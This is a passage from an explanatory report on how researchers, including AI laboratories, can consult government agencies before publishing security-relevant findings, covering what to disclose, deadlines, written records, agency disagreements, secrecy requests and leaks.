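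Researchers abroad can usually refuse an American request without breaking any law, though their employer may have American customers or use American chips. Some are more restricted by their own governments. Under rules that took effect in China in 2021, makers of network products have to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher therefore could not copy Anthropic's approach by sending drafts about such a flaw to cryptographers around the world.

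### What to send and what to ask

The first message should explain what the result would let somebody do, which systems it affects, how confident the researcher is and when they plan to publish. It should leave out the code, the weights and any instructions for reproducing the result, because government computers get hacked and the researcher cannot take a method back from an agency that has decided it is useful.

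Sending officials too little can also cause trouble, as Rivest's vague grant proposal for RSA did. If officials cannot judge the result from the short version, the researcher can offer to show the full result to a named specialist, in person and on the researcher's own machine.

Failed attempts also belong in the message. CIRG asks AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each. An official who hears that a model broke one program would worry less if they also knew it had failed against 50 others.

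"May we publish?" is a poor question, because an official who fears blame has every reason to say no, and a plain yes teaches the researcher nothing. It also hands over a decision that the law leaves with the author. The laboratory with the power station method would learn more by asking:

- whether anyone has attacked this control software in the past year;
- how many power stations still connect it to the internet;
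- when a repair could reach most of them.

The laboratory can then weigh the answers against the benefits of publishing, which the official may know little about.

### Deadlines, reasons and a record

A consultation without a deadline can delay publication indefinitely, even if nobody has ordered a ban. The researcher might write that the paper will appear on 1 March and that any objection should arrive by 15 February. Anthropic published its lattice papers 14 days after sharing the drafts. That suited results with no practical danger, but an attack on working systems would need longer. If officials ask for more time, the researcher should ask how they will use it. A three-week delay is easier to accept if officials need it to finish a patch than if they only want time to think.

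The researcher should also decide what to do if no reply comes. An agency may not reply because it sees no problem or because nobody has opened the file, so it helps to ask whether a specialist has read the material.

Officials who object to publication should give a reason. The researcher can ask whether the objection rests on a fact about attackers, a technical judgment or a preference for caution, and what would resolve it. If officials say the reason is classified, they can still disclose who is at risk and how soon, and a large laboratory can send an employee with a security clearance to hear the rest. A university group could ask the agency to brief an outside scientist whom both sides trust. The group would then learn at least whether someone with no stake in the agency's reputation found the classified evidence convincing.

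Phone calls need a written record, as the conflicting accounts of Lutnick's call to Altman show. A researcher can avoid such a dispute by emailing the official a summary the same day and asking for corrections. The record should give the date, the official's name and agency, and whether the official was offering advice, making a request or issuing an order. Otherwise, colleagues who hear about the call secondhand can mistake a tentative remark for a government ban. The record should leave out the dangerous details of the result, because it may leak.

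### When agencies disagree

Agencies can describe the same result very differently, as in the two official statements of 2 December. A researcher who hears conflicting advice should ask each agency the same question and find out where their answers differ.

If two agencies disagree about a fact, one probably has evidence that the other lacks, and the researcher can ask them to share what they know with each other. If they agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept, neither has a better claim to be right, and the choice stays with the researcher unless one of them issues a lawful order.

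A researcher can list the agencies to consult before hearing from any of them. This guards against always following the most cautious agency, which would give every agency a veto, and against the opposite mistake of calling more agencies until one approves.

### When an official asks for silence

A request for silence should specify what information it covers and when it ends, and should leave the researcher free to warn the people at risk. In May 2026 Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that non-disclosure agreements had prevented participants in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic cybersecurity programme, from sharing information about critical flaws with the people who needed to repair them. His office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic then added exceptions to the agreements.

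Outside reviewers also need some freedom to speak publicly. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the experts who know about the December findings have sworn secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. He adds that NIST named no algorithms in its only statement on the subject. Reviewers under such restrictions cannot publicly correct an official's mistake, so the researcher should agree with them in advance on what they may say.

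Silence is harder to defend once a rumour has spread. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared in the days before the companies and the White House coordinated their statements. A US official felt the need to say that people did not have to hoard food.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, would have liked everyone to wait patiently for Anthropic's papers, and thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That works while the result is still secret. Once it starts to leak, the advice in Eurasia Review is more useful. The article recommends publishing a short, dated statement of what is known, who has checked it, what people should do and when to expect more. Its example is the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency put the asteroid's chance of hitting Earth at 2.8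 per cent, then cut the figure to 0.001 per cent a week later. Because the agency dated each estimate, readers could see that new observations had changed it.

Such a statement has to name the result it covers. On 30 November Anthropic said that its lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security. This was true of the lattice papers, but the company had very probably already found the separate weaknesses it confirmed five days later. A reader who took the reassurance to cover all of Anthropic's research would have been wrong.

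### What AI researchers have supported

AI researchers have shown more enthusiasm for reviewing one another than for review by officials. In 2021 the Partnership on AI published six recommendations on managing the risks of AI research:

- researchers should disclose more about their work and its possible consequences, and think about those consequences throughout a project;
- research leaders should review the risks early and commend people who point them out;
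- conferences and journals should consider possible harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

None of the six gives governments a role. The advice to start early also applies to consultation, because a researcher who first thinks about misuse the week before a conference deadline has no time to ask anyone.

The best survey dates from September and October 2019, when Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They received 524 replies, from 17 per cent of those they contacted. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that institutions doing machine learning research should review work for possible harms before publication. Respondents trusted international and scientific organisations most to shape AI in the public interest, and put little trust in national militaries.

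The survey question was about institutions reviewing research, so the result does not show that 59 per cent of respondents would have welcomed a call from a military agency such as the NSA. People who care about ethics may also have been more likely to respond. The survey predates ChatGPT and every government intervention of 2026, and opinions could have moved in either direction since.

### Does consultation invite control?

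Critics can point to NIST's reliance on the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG as a case where an adviser ended up in control. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel that examined the mistake, concluded that NIST had "deferred extensively to the NSA" instead of using its own judgment, according to Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*. Consultation can also become obligatory without a change in the law if people start to see anyone who skips it as reckless.

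Consulting officials carries a real risk, but keeping quiet offers less protection than it seems to. Officials learned about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon, and they issued their order whether or not Anthropic wanted their views. Voluntary review has also been milder than its critics feared, since the scheme that the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed never became compulsory. NIST erred by accepting an answer it could not check. A researcher with an independent estimate, an outside reviewer and a publication date is better placed to say no.

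Small groups should take the objection more seriously. A company can handle a month of argument with an agency, but a doctoral student with a thesis to finish may drop the paper. For an ordinary result with a low chance of harm, the student can reasonably ask two experienced colleagues instead of officials.

### Borrowed authority

A company can also use consultation to make its own choice look official. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI mentioned their close consultation with the government in their December statement, which the White House then circulated. Readers cannot tell which details officials wanted withheld and which the companies wanted to keep from competitors. Mentioning consultation could also make a publication look safer than it is, because an agency that received a draft may not have read it, let alone approved it.

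A paper could make the agency's role clear in one or two sentences: "We consulted CISA, which asked for a two-week delay. We agreed, and the decision to publish was ours." If the agency refuses to be named, the company should leave the consultation out of its publicity, since nobody can check an endorsement from an unnamed official. CIRG's assessment is more useful to readers than a line about government contacts because it gives reasons that other cryptographers can test.
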